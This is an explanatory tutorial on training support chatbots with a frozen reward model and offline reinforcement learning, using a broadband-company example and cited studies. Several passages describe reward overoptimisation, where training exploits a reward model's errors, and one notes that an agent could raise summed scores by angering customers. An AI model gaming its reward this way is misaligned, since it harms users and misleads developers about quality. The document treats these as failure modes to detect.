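# Training dialogue agents with a frozen reward model and off-policy reinforcement learning

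## How the method works and the terms it needs

A dialogue agent is a program, today usually a large language model, that answers people in conversation. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for changing such a program so that its behaviour earns a higher numerical score, called the reward. In one way of applying it to dialogue, developers first train a reward model, which takes a conversation and a response and predicts how good people would find the response. They then freeze the reward model, meaning they stop updating it, and use its scores to train the agent. The training uses responses or whole conversations that the agent's current version did not produce. This is called off-policy learning, where "policy" means the agent's rule of behaviour.

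A broadband company might have a support chatbot and two million recorded chats, about one in fifty of which customers rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The standard way to improve the chatbot is trial and error, in which it tries different responses on live customers and training makes the successful ones more probable. Partway through training, the chatbot would still give paying customers a lot of bad answers.

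*CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) cites the cost of such trials as the reason for training a task-oriented chatbot on static datasets instead. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about sales chatbots, and adds that a business whose staff already answer customers can record those conversations. Safety is another reason. A bot that learns from strangers in real time can pick up inappropriate behaviour from them, so *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) argues that developers need to train and test the agent before they release it.

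Meta ran a project similar to the broadband example. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a response, and about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected a million examples from these conversations. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the response and a label showing whether the response got a heart. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the probability of a heart. They then used that model and two others, which scored helpfulness and safety, to provide the rewards for training a 70-billion-parameter agent.

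### Dialogue as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning requires the task to be stated as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each state, a rule for how an action leads to the next state, and a reward for each step. In dialogue, the state at turn $t$ is the history $h_t$, which is everything both sides have written up to and including the user's latest message. The agent's action is its response $y_t$. Adding this response and the user's reply to the history gives $h_{t+1}$. A reward $r_t$ may arrive at every turn or only at the end, for instance when the customer confirms that the connection works.

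A conversation is more than a series of separate questions because the user's reply depends on the agent's response. If a customer writes that the internet is down, the agent can recommend a restart or ask which light on the router is red, and the two responses lead to different conversations. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-turn interaction, defines the quality of a turn by its immediate helpfulness and by how it shapes the turns after it. The user's goals and patience also matter, but the agent can't observe them directly and has to infer them from the conversation history.

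The quantity that captures these later effects is the return, the total reward from a given turn to the end of the conversation at turn $T$:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If the customer's problem is resolved two turns from now, for a reward of 1, and no earlier turn earns a reward, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ the return now is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Much work on language models does not discount rewards. In the usual set-up, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes, the episode ends after one response, and the return is just that response's reward.

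An "action" can be a token (a word or piece of a word), a whole response, or a choice among ready-made responses. In *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023), each action is a token, and the state is the conversation history plus the tokens of the response so far. Each new token extends the state in a fully predictable way, and a reward comes when the response is complete. The other person's reply adds uncertainty only between responses. In *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations* (2023), for example, a special token ends the agent's utterance, and the user's reply is then added to the state. When the action is a whole response, it receives a single score. The Alexa Prize chatbot in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017), an early complete instance of the method, chooses among ready-made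 responses.

The size of an action affects both how many options the agent has at each step and how many steps a response takes. When each action is a token, the number of options is large but finite (Jaques and colleagues used a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens), and a single response takes many steps. Treating a whole response as one action shortens the sequence, but there are too many possible actions to list. Choosing among candidates keeps both numbers small, but the agent can never do better than its best candidate.

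The dialogue agent is a policy, written $\pi(y \mid h)$, which assigns a probability to each possible response $y$ given the history $h$. For a language model, this probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, so a policy over tokens is also a policy over responses. The behaviour policy, written $\mu(y \mid h)$, is the source of the recorded responses, such as last year's chatbot, another company's model, a person at a help desk, or a mixture. Jaques and colleagues, for example, trained more than 40 dialogue models and collected their conversations with users into one dataset. Some methods for learning from records need $\mu$, but it is not known exactly when people wrote the responses or when the logs lack the model's probabilities.

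### What the training maximises

The usual objective asks for a high score from the reward model and subtracts a charge for moving away from a known starting point:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h)}\big[r(h,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{h \sim D}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid h)\big)\big]$$

- $J(\pi)$ is the number that training tries to make as large as possible by changing the policy $\pi$.
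- $D$ is the collection of histories, and $h \sim D$ means a history drawn from it.
- $y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h)$ means a response drawn from the policy under training.
- $r(h,y)$ is the frozen reward model's score for response $y$ to history $h$.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, the average over all those draws.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a fixed copy of some earlier model, most often the one from which training started.
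- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.
- $\beta$, a positive number that the developer picks, sets the price of that distance.

The KL divergence for one history is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid h)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid h)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two models agree completely and large when the policy puts much of its probability on responses that the reference model makes very unlikely. The whole second term of the objective is called the KL penalty. Jaques and colleagues use a version for complete conversations. They divide the conversation's reward by a constant $c$ and subtract the policy's divergence from a pretrained language model. Multiplying through by $c$ gives the same form as above, with $c$ in place of $\beta$.

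One can work out which policy this objective favours. Maximising $J$ is the same as minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Moving the reward inside the logarithm, and dividing by a normalising constant $Z(h)$ so that the probabilities add up to one, turns this average into a KL divergence between $\pi$ and a particular distribution, plus a term that does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions are equal. The best policy, as Lambert derives it, is therefore

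$$\pi^*(y \mid h) = \frac{1}{Z(h)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid h)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(h,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the reference model recommends a restart with probability 0.9 and asks about the red light with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores the restart 0 and the question 1. With $\beta = 2$, the best policy asks about the light 15% of the time. This rises to 45% with $\beta = 0.5$ and to more than 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$, because when $\beta$ is small, the reward model's scores almost completely determine the policy's choice.

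The same holds when the score is wrong. If the reward model overrates a response by 0.5, the odds of that response against a correctly scored one are multiplied by $\exp(0.5/\beta)$, which is about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and about 148 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Optimising hard against an imperfect score can therefore lead to overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

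The objective also shows the basic difficulty of learning from records. It averages over responses drawn from $\pi$, the policy under training, but the broadband company's records contain responses drawn from $\mu$, the old chatbot's policy. A plain average over the records therefore measures how well the old chatbot did rather than how well $\pi$ would do.

### From on-policy to offline

Learning is on-policy when each update uses responses that the current policy has just produced, and off-policy when the responses come from another policy. Levine and colleagues treat "off-policy" as an umbrella term because many off-policy methods still collect data during training. In these methods, each new version of the policy adds its experience to a store, and training draws on the whole store. Offline learning, the strictest form, uses a fixed dataset collected before training, and the policy does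 not interact with real users until training is over.

A developer can choose a point between offline and online training by setting one number. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, keep two copies of the agent. One generates responses and the other learns from them, and every $s$ updates the generating copy receives the learner's current parameters. Training is fully online when $s = 1$, because the responses always come from the latest version, and offline when $s = \infty$, because the generating copy never changes. Values in between (they use 5, 10 and 100) give semi-online training. The staleness of a response is the number of updates between producing it and learning from it, which ranges from 0 to $s - 1$.

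In that scheme, even the offline responses come from a known model, the agent as it was before training. The broadband company's logs may come from several retired systems and some human staff. The term "offline" covers both cases, but in the company's case the distance between $\mu$ and $\pi$ can be large before the first update.

Lambert notes that people who tune models on preference data often use "on-policy" more loosely, for anything generated by the version of the model they are about to train. By the strict definition, those responses are off-policy from the second update onwards. Exact on-policy training is also hard to achieve in large systems, because they generate text with one piece of software and train with another. The two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when the parameters are identical.

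### Three distributions

There are three bodies of conversation in the broadband example, and much of the trouble with this method comes from treating them as one:

- the reward model's training data, here the 40,000 or so rated chats;
- the behaviour policy's output, here all two million recorded chats;
- the current policy's output, the responses that the new agent would give and the conversations that would follow from them.

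*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the standard procedure. A model trained to imitate example answers writes pairs of responses, people pick the better response in each pair, and the reward model learns from their choices. The policy starts as a copy of the same imitation-trained model, so at the first update the reward model scores the same kind of text it learned from. Each later update moves the policy away from that text, while the reward model stays fixed. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes this movement as a shift from a source distribution to a target distribution.

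Ackermann and colleagues say that the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the data used to train the reward model. This is true in their procedure because the reference model generated those data. It may not be true for the broadband company. If the company's ratings are of last year's chatbot and its reference model is a newly bought language model, the penalty keeps the new agent close to a model whose responses the reward model has never scored. Developers who rely on the penalty for protection should check which of the three distributions it keeps the agent close to.

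The reward model's scores become unreliable when the current policy's output differs from the data the reward model was trained on. A gap between the current policy's output and the behaviour policy's causes a different problem, a lack of evidence about what would have happened if the agent had said something else. Levine and colleagues call such questions counterfactual. A policy must depart from the recorded behaviour to improve on it, but the further it departs, the less evidence the records provide about the result.

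Histories and responses can drift from the training records separately. *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that every history in offline training comes from the records, so none is unfamiliar, but the policy may well favour responses that the records lack. After release, histories drift too, except at the first user message, because they contain the agent's own earlier responses.

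Levine and colleagues use a known result about imitation to show why this matters more in long conversations. Suppose an agent is trained on the correct response to every recorded history but still makes mistakes at a rate $\varepsilon$ on similar histories. Over $H$ turns, the best general upper bound on its expected number of mistakes grows with $H^2\varepsilon$, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar histories where it makes more. If the agent could also learn the correct responses to histories that its own behaviour creates, the bound would grow only with $H\varepsilon$. For twenty turns and a 1% error rate, these terms are 4 and 0.2. These are worst-case figures, and a patient user may steer the conversation back to the kind of history the agent was trained on.

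### Three ways to use the frozen model

The company still has to decide which responses the frozen reward model will score.

The reward model can be used to score only the recorded responses. It scores each response in the archive once, and training then makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Training generates no new text, and the reward model is not needed after scoring. Its mistakes about responses that nobody ever gave do not affect these scores, but good responses missing from the archive get no score either, and the archive provides less evidence about the policy's responses as the policy moves away from $\mu$.

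The reward model can instead score responses from an older copy of the policy. The copy answers a batch of recorded histories, the reward model scores the answers, and the policy learns from them for some number of updates before the copy is refreshed. Lanchantin and colleagues use this method for open-ended requests, with an existing reward model that gives each response a single number. The responses are only slightly out of date, but they are new text, and the reward model may not have been trained on anything like them.

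Alternatively, the current policy can generate new responses to recorded histories for every update. Han and colleagues did roughly this, sampling four candidates for a prompt from production traffic and training on the selected one. This makes learning on-policy for the responses, but the histories and the messages that followed them still come from the old chatbot's conversations. The customer's recorded reply is of little use if the new chatbot says something different from the old one. The reward model can score the new response, but the score covers only a single turn unless the model was trained to predict how conversations end. Li and colleagues make a corresponding distinction between static settings, where the histories are fixed in advance, and interactive ones, where the next message depends on the response.

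Which errors can reach the policy depends on which responses are scored. If only archived responses are scored, the reward model directly influences training only through existing text, but the policy is exposed to gaps in the records. Scoring fresh responses fills those gaps with the reward model's predictions, some of which are wrong, and training will push the policy toward responses the reward model overrates. Using responses from an older copy of the policy brings some of both problems, in proportions that depend on how often the copy is refreshed.

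### The steps in order

1. Collect ratings, comparisons or outcomes, train the reward model on them, test it on examples held back from training, and freeze it.
2. Choose the conversations from which the agent will learn, and find out as far as possible which policy produced them.
3. Pick the reference model, the value of $\beta$ and the responses that the reward model will score.
4. Update the policy, either by reweighting recorded responses or with estimates of the return.
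5. Keep count of the computation that reuse saves and of how stale the data have become.
6. Compare the frozen model's scores with new human judgements of the current policy's responses, and retrain the reward model or stop if they diverge.
7. Estimate the new policy's performance from the records, then release it to a small share of users before the rest.

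## Training the reward model and deciding whether to freeze it

The broadband company first has to choose what its reward model will learn to predict. It already has thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings for about 40,000 chats. It could also pay people to compare responses, record whether each problem was solved, look at how customers reacted, or have a language model grade the chats. The choice affects the training loss, which is the number that training minimizes, and which responses the finished model can score.

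### Ratings and comparisons

A rating attaches a number to a single response. If people gave response $y_i$ to history $h_i$ the rating $s_i$, developers can fit a reward model $r_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, by minimising the squared error over all $n$ ratings:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_\theta(h_i,y_i) - s_i\big)^2$$

Predicting the average rating minimizes this loss. If three customers rate the same answer 5, 5 and 1, the best prediction is 3.67. For yes-or-no labels such as thumbs up or down, developers more often train the model to predict a probability, as Han and colleagues did with hearts.

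Ratings suit recorded chats because a log usually contains only one response to each conversation history, so there is no other response to compare it with. But people use rating scales differently, so one customer's 3 may be another's 5. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a study of simulated robots, notes that people find it hard to score behaviour reliably and much easier to say which of two behaviours is better.

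To collect comparisons, developers show a person two responses to the same history and ask for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns the two scores into a probability that the person will choose the first:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid h) = \frac{\exp r_\theta(h,y_1)}{\exp r_\theta(h,y_1) + \exp r_\theta(h,y_2)}$$

Training makes the choices that people really made as probable as possible. For a single pair, this means minimising the loss that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give as

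$$L(\theta) = \log\Big(1 + \exp\big(r_\theta(h,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r_\theta(h,y_{\text{chosen}})\big)\Big)$$

Suppose a customer's internet is down, and the model scores a question about the red light 1.2 and a recommendation to restart 0.2. The difference of 1 gives a 73% probability that a person will prefer the question. The loss is 0.31 if the person prefers the question and 1.31 if they prefer the restart. The slope of the loss, which sets how strongly this pair changes the scores, is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly change it more than pairs that it ranks correctly.

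The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both would leave it unchanged. Comparisons therefore do not fix a zero point, and the model could score every response to an angry customer higher than every response to a calm one. This is harmless when the agent learns single responses, because a constant added to all the scores for one history cancels out in the normalising constant $Z(h)$ of the best policy. But if the developer adds up scores over a conversation, the agent could raise its total by making customers angry.

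### Reactions and machine grades

Users also judge an agent implicitly, by thanking it, swearing at it or leaving. Jaques and colleagues computed rewards from signals such as the sentiment and laughter in users' replies. These reactions are free and come from the people the agent serves. But the reward can't be computed until a user has reacted to a response, so the company can compute it for archived chats but not for a response its new chatbot has just written.

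A model that scores a response from only the history and the response itself can handle both. The company can train one to predict reactions before they happen, as Han and colleagues' model does. The company must leave the customer's next message out of the model's input. Otherwise the model will learn to recognise a thank-you, which doesn't help it score a response that nobody has answered yet.

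A language model can also grade responses using written instructions. This needs few human labels, and developers can change the criteria by editing the prompt. But the grades can be right for the wrong reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user whose presentation went terribly. The grader correctly picks the more sympathetic of two replies, but explains that it chose this reply because it has a bulleted list. An agent trained on such grades could learn to write lists.

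### Dividing a conversation's score among its turns

The company cares more about whether the connection works at the end of a chat than about how any single response looks. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the Bradley–Terry loss to whole conversations for a similar reason. Comparing two long conversations takes people a lot of time, so most of the commonly used datasets contain single-turn pairs or conversations that differ only in the last turn. The researchers therefore had Gemini 1.5 Pro play both user and assistant, and told it to answer worse at every turn of one conversation in each pair. They added 31,000 such pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones.

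They then tested the reward model by letting it choose the best of several candidate responses at each of three turns. The resulting conversations were judged better than those chosen by a reward model trained without the extra pairs. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro both created the training pairs and judged the conversations, so the test may partly measure agreement with Gemini.

A score for a whole conversation does not show which responses led to it. Suppose an agent greets the customer, recommends a pointless restart, asks about the red light and then gives the right fix, for a final reward of 1. The simplest approach is to give each response the discounted return. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this is 0.73 for the greeting, 0.81 for the pointless restart, 0.9 for the question and 1 for the fix. Restarts also occur in chats that fail, so over many chats their average return will fall below that of better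 responses, but detecting this difference takes a lot of data.

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them*, trained a model to divide the score instead. They worked on task-oriented dialogue, in which an agent books hotels or trains, and their reward model gives every turn its own number. The total for a conversation $\tau$ is

$$J(\tau;\theta) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_\theta(\text{turn } t)$$

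In the simplest version, the Bradley–Terry loss compares the summed turn rewards of two conversations, and training raises the total for the better one. Individual turns have no labels. The model learns how to divide the total among them because it applies the same function to every conversation, so a kind of turn that appears mostly in good conversations needs a high reward for the totals to come out in the right order.

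Feng and colleagues extended this to $N$ conversations at a time, using two losses. RewardNet converts the known scores $S(\tau_i)$ and the predicted totals into shares that add up to one, and trains the predicted shares to match the known ones:

$$L_{\text{RewardNet}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{S(\tau_i)}{\sum_k S(\tau_k)}\,\log\frac{\Phi(J(\tau_i;\theta))}{\sum_k \Phi(J(\tau_k;\theta))}$$

Here $\Phi$ is an increasing function with positive values, such as the exponential. Three conversations with scores of 100, 60 and 40 have target shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. RewardMLE uses only the order of the conversations, which makes it safer when the scores are inaccurate. With the conversations sorted from best to worst, it minimises

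$$L_{\text{RewardMLE}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\Phi(J(\tau_i;\theta))}{\sum_{k=i}^{N}\Phi(J(\tau_k;\theta))}$$

Each fraction is the probability of picking the best conversation from those that remain.

Feng and colleagues tested the learned rewards on MultiWOZ 2.0, a collection of dialogues about travel and local services with 8,438 training examples. They trained an existing system, MinTL, on the recorded responses, using the rewards to weight them. The test metric, the Combined Score, averages two task-completion rates and adds a measure of word overlap with the recorded human responses. MinTL scored 97.8 without learned rewards. CASPI, an earlier method that learns its rewards from pairs of conversations, scored 104.8, RewardNet with three conversations at a time scored 106.3, and RewardMLE with five scored 106.4. Most of the gain therefore came from using learned rewards, whichever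 method learned them. With a tenth of the training data, RewardNet scored 99.1, more than MinTL scored with all of it.

The agent was tested on the Combined Score, which had also supplied the ranking used to train the reward model, and this is the weak point of the evaluation. However, ten people also rated responses at 50 randomly chosen turns and found the new model's responses more appropriate and more fluent than those of the two strongest earlier systems.

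### Rewards from what an expert did next

*Grounded in Reality* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives a reward for each turn without any score for the conversation as a whole. It uses recorded chats in which pharmacists ask customers about their symptoms. For every turn, a language model reads the rest of the chat and lists the important new facts that the pharmacist went on to obtain. The right decision at that turn is to continue if the list contains any facts and to stop if it is empty.

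The agent has to produce a question together with a decision to continue or stop, and its reward is

$$R = R_s\,(1 + w R_a) + \Omega$$

- $R_s$ is 1 if the decision matches the pharmacist's and 0 if it does not.
- $R_a$ is 1 for a question that precisely targets a fact on the list, 0.5 for a relevant but imprecise question and 0 for an irrelevant one.
- $w$ is a positive weight that the developer chooses.
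- $\Omega$ is an adjustment for matters such as format and length.

With $w = 1$ and $\Omega = 0$, a precise question receives a reward of 2 and a vague one receives 1.5. Even an excellent question receives 0 if the agent stops when it should have continued, or continues when it should have stopped.

The list comes from the rest of the recorded conversation, but the grader does not need a customer's answer to the agent's new question. The method can therefore score questions no pharmacist asked, as long as they follow a recorded history. However, it gives no credit for a good question about something the pharmacist overlooked. Wei and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for conversations that end without an important safety question, such as one about allergies.

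Both the list and the grades come from a language model, so Wei and colleagues calibrate the prompts against small sets of human judgements. Another language model proposes new wordings, and they keep the extraction prompt whose lists best match human-verified lists and the grading prompt whose scores have the smallest squared error against human scores. They also remove generic facts from the lists. For example, pharmacists often ask whether a customer is pregnant, so if pregnancy stayed on the lists, the agent could learn to ask about it whatever the customer's complaint.

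Wei and colleagues trained on 1,600 chats and tested on 400. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of questions with the top grade rose from 13% to 41%, and the share of conversations the model correctly ended after reaching their goal rose from 16% to 93%. Training the same model to imitate the pharmacists' next messages gave 8% top-grade questions and 74% correct endings. When they removed the reward for stopping, correct endings fell to 2%. These tests measure agreement with the same kind of extracted lists that produced the rewards, so they do not show how real customers would respond.

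Wei and colleagues also deployed a 32-billion-parameter version, trained on a much larger dataset, in an online medication service with thousands of daily users. In a four-week live test, its complete-information rate was 93%, and 88% of its questions counted as good. Chats led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as in historical data from a parallel service with human staff. Because this comparison uses historical data rather than the test's control group, which used the previous model, differences between the customers or the periods could explain part of the increase. A purchase also does not show that the customer got the right medicine.

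### What freezing buys

Wei and colleagues regularly add difficult cases from the live service to their human-checked examples, recalibrate the grader and retrain the agent. A developer who freezes the reward model recalibrates it only between training runs. Freezing has to cover everything that affects a score, including the prompt, the conversation format and any rescaling. A company that rents its reward model from another firm also needs a fixed version, since an update by the provider could change the scores during training.

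Freezing the reward model keeps the training target fixed. Some methods estimate the return from rewards collected at different times, and if the reward model changes in between, the estimates mix scores from different versions of the model. Freezing also keeps stored scores valid. The broadband company can score its two million recorded responses once and reuse the results in every training run, whereas rescoring them after each of ten updates to the reward model would require another 20 million scores.

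Freezing also makes runs comparable. If the company trains one agent with $\beta = 0.1$ and another with $\beta = 0.5$, the same reward model can score both. Scores from two versions of a Bradley–Terry model may differ by an arbitrary constant, so a rise from 1.5 under one version to 2.0 under another doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has improved.

Lee and colleagues chose to keep updating the reward model. In their method, PEBBLE, a simulated robot stores its experience and learns from it repeatedly, while a teacher compares short clips of its behaviour and the reward model learns from the comparisons. An earlier method handled the changing rewards by learning on-policy, which discards old experience along with its outdated rewards but needs much more new data. PEBBLE keeps the old experience and recomputes all the rewards in it after every reward model update. Recomputing the rewards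 considerably improved the performance of a four-legged robot learning to walk from 1,400 comparisons, with a program that knew the true reward as the teacher.

Rescoring takes fairly little compute when the reward model is a small network whose input is a robot's joint positions, but far more when a language model with billions of parameters has to process every conversation again.

A frozen reward model cannot be updated to correct its errors in scoring the new policy's responses, so training can keep exploiting those errors.

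### Testing on unfamiliar policies

The company should look for the reward model's mistakes before freezing it, because they will stay in place for the whole run. It should train the model on the chats from all but one of the old chatbots, then test it on the chats from the remaining one. Splitting the 40,000 rated chats at random is a poor check because responses from the same chatbots end up in both the training and test sets.

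*Divergent Paths* (2026) includes an experiment of this kind with AI agents that carry out tasks. It measures the chance that the scoring model ranks a random successful run above a random failed one. For runs by a model absent from training, this chance averaged 0.795 when the training data came from one other model and 0.835 when they came from two, compared with about 0.86 for familiar models. All the models had attempted the same tasks, so the gain came from the variety of models. On unfamiliar sets of tasks, however, the trained scoring model did no better than an untrained one. If chats work the same way, the company could expect a reward model trained on several chatbots to score a new one's chats reasonably well, but should not trust a model trained on billing questions to judge advice about routers.

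Changes in wording can also reduce a reward model's accuracy. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment in which replacing some words in the responses with random ones reduced accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%.

The most direct test of the reward model uses answers from the agent that the company is about to train. The agent answers each of a few hundred recorded dialogue histories twice, people pick the better answer in each pair, and the reward model is scored on how often it agrees with them. With 300 pairs and an accuracy of 75%, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, which is small enough to reveal a serious problem but too large to choose between two similar reward models.

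### Testing for length, style and generic replies

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for length bias using school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words) and a wordy version of the correct answer (477 words). An unbiased model would prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer was short or wordy. An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but often picked the wordy version. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long right one. The newer models' developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and the paper concludes that such efforts can overcorrect.

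The company can test this on its own comparisons. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds one test from pairs in which people preferred the shorter response and the other was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. A reward model that always favoured short responses would pass this test, so the company also needs pairs in which people preferred the longer response. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues in which two corrections for length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people favoured the longer response.

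The broadband company should also check how its reward model scores expressions of doubt. When Fein and colleagues put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" before the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. They also found that reward models give higher or lower scores to text that resembles the writing of particular language models. This could affect the company because its archive contains replies from both staff and several chatbots. It should compare each source's average score with its average customer rating.

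To check whether the reward model favors generic replies, the company can pair one stock answer, such as an apology followed by a request for more details, with a thousand different histories. If this answer usually scores higher than the response the customer actually received, the agent may learn to give it to everyone. The company can also pair real responses with the wrong histories. If the scores don't drop sharply, they depend little on what the customer said.

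### What benchmark scores predict

A company that wants to use an existing reward model will probably look at its benchmark results. For most of RewardBench 2's 1,865 prompts, the model has to pick the one correct response out of four. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the scores of 113 reward models on this benchmark and their usefulness in best-of-N sampling, which means generating several responses (here 16) and keeping the one the reward model scores highest.

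Benchmark scores predicted training results much less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train an agent with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that learns from the agent's own newly generated responses. The agent averaged 54.1 on a set of tasks before training, and reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised that to around 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models, which had started from a different language model than the agent, gave little or no improvement. Results also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from the prompts used to train the agent.

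Scores on later benchmarks still don't reliably predict results after PPO. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models respect individual users' preferences, reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between its scores and those results. The correlations for the two benchmarks it was compared with were 0.03 and 0.14.

Lai and colleagues tested two language-model graders, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that scored within one percentage point of each other on three benchmarks. Rewards rose steadily when either one was used to train an agent, but the agent trained with Qwen3-14B improved on other tests while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. On one benchmark, the graders gave unsound reasons for 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct choices and 59% of RRM-32B's. Across all the graders tested, ordinary accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the agents' later performance.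 Counting a choice as correct only if its reason was also sound raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96. The size of this improvement may not carry over to other graders, because Lai and colleagues tested only a small number, including several of their own, and used another language model to judge the reasons. Most reward models output only a number, so they have no reasons to check.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why a reward model's accuracy can be misleading. The analysis covers policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which raise the probability of responses that score above the policy's current average. If the average is 0.5 and a bad response wrongly scores 0.1 instead of 0.3, the error hardly matters, because training makes that response less likely either way. An error also has little effect if the policy almost never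 gives the response.

Some errors in the reward model even help training. In one simulation, the best response is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the mediocre response is much more common at the start, a policy trained with these correct rewards concentrates on it and gets stuck there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy moves straight to the best one.

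Shang and colleagues therefore changed the accuracy measure so that a wrong ranking does not count if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model in place of human judges. The new measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

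In the experiments by Malik and colleagues and by Shang and colleagues, the agent trained on responses it had generated itself. If the broadband company scores only its archived responses, the reward model's task is closer to ranking existing text, as in best-of-N sampling, so benchmark scores might be a better guide, though none of these experiments tested that.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a successful reward model instead of using the finished model. For the company, this means starting the reward model from the same language model as the agent and training it on customers' questions like those in the chats the agent will learn from.

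## Choosing the conversations to learn from

With its reward model frozen, the broadband company can choose the conversations its agent will learn from. Its archive of two million chats is the obvious place to start. It can also use conversations with other companies' models, record its own support staff, or have a language model add to the old chats.

### Sources of conversations

Conversations with earlier versions of the agent come from the right customers, and the new agent could plausibly have written most of the responses. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used such conversations to train 15 successive models for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, Meta collected new conversations, retrained its reward models and trained the next version. Each time, it also rebuilt part of the training data from the latest traffic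 to keep the data close to what the current model would write. Seven of the eight versions tested on the public increased engagement. But engagement would be a poor goal for a support chatbot, because a customer with a broken connection wants a short conversation.

Other models' conversations offer more variety. *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) lists two large public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million conversations between real users and 25 models, and WildChat has a million conversations with ChatGPT. But few of these users will have asked about routers, and the company can't calculate how probable each response was under a model it has no access to.

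Support staff may know solutions that no chatbot has tried, but their chats need careful handling because staff can do things the agent can't, such as testing the line or granting a refund. Staff may also get the hardest cases. If the old chatbot handed them every customer it failed to help, staff chats will end badly more often, and a simple comparison will make good human responses look worse than the chatbot's.

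### What to record

A log for offline learning contains at least the input, the output and a reward. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) adds the output's probability under the system that produced it, which developers need to correct for that system's tendency to produce some outputs more often than others. The company should start recording the following items before it needs them, because it may not be able to recover them later.

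| Item | What the company can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Full history, including hidden instructions and any customer data the model saw | Score the response fairly, or compute its probability under the new policy |
| Exact response, before any reformatting | Train on what the model really produced |
| Probability of each token under the behaviour policy | Use importance weights, in training or in off-policy evaluation |
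| Model version and sampling settings | Measure staleness, recompute lost probabilities, or test the reward model on a chatbot it was not trained on |
| Later turns and the outcome | Compute returns or train a Q-function |
| Whether the customer had a chance to rate the chat, and whether they did | Correct for missing ratings |

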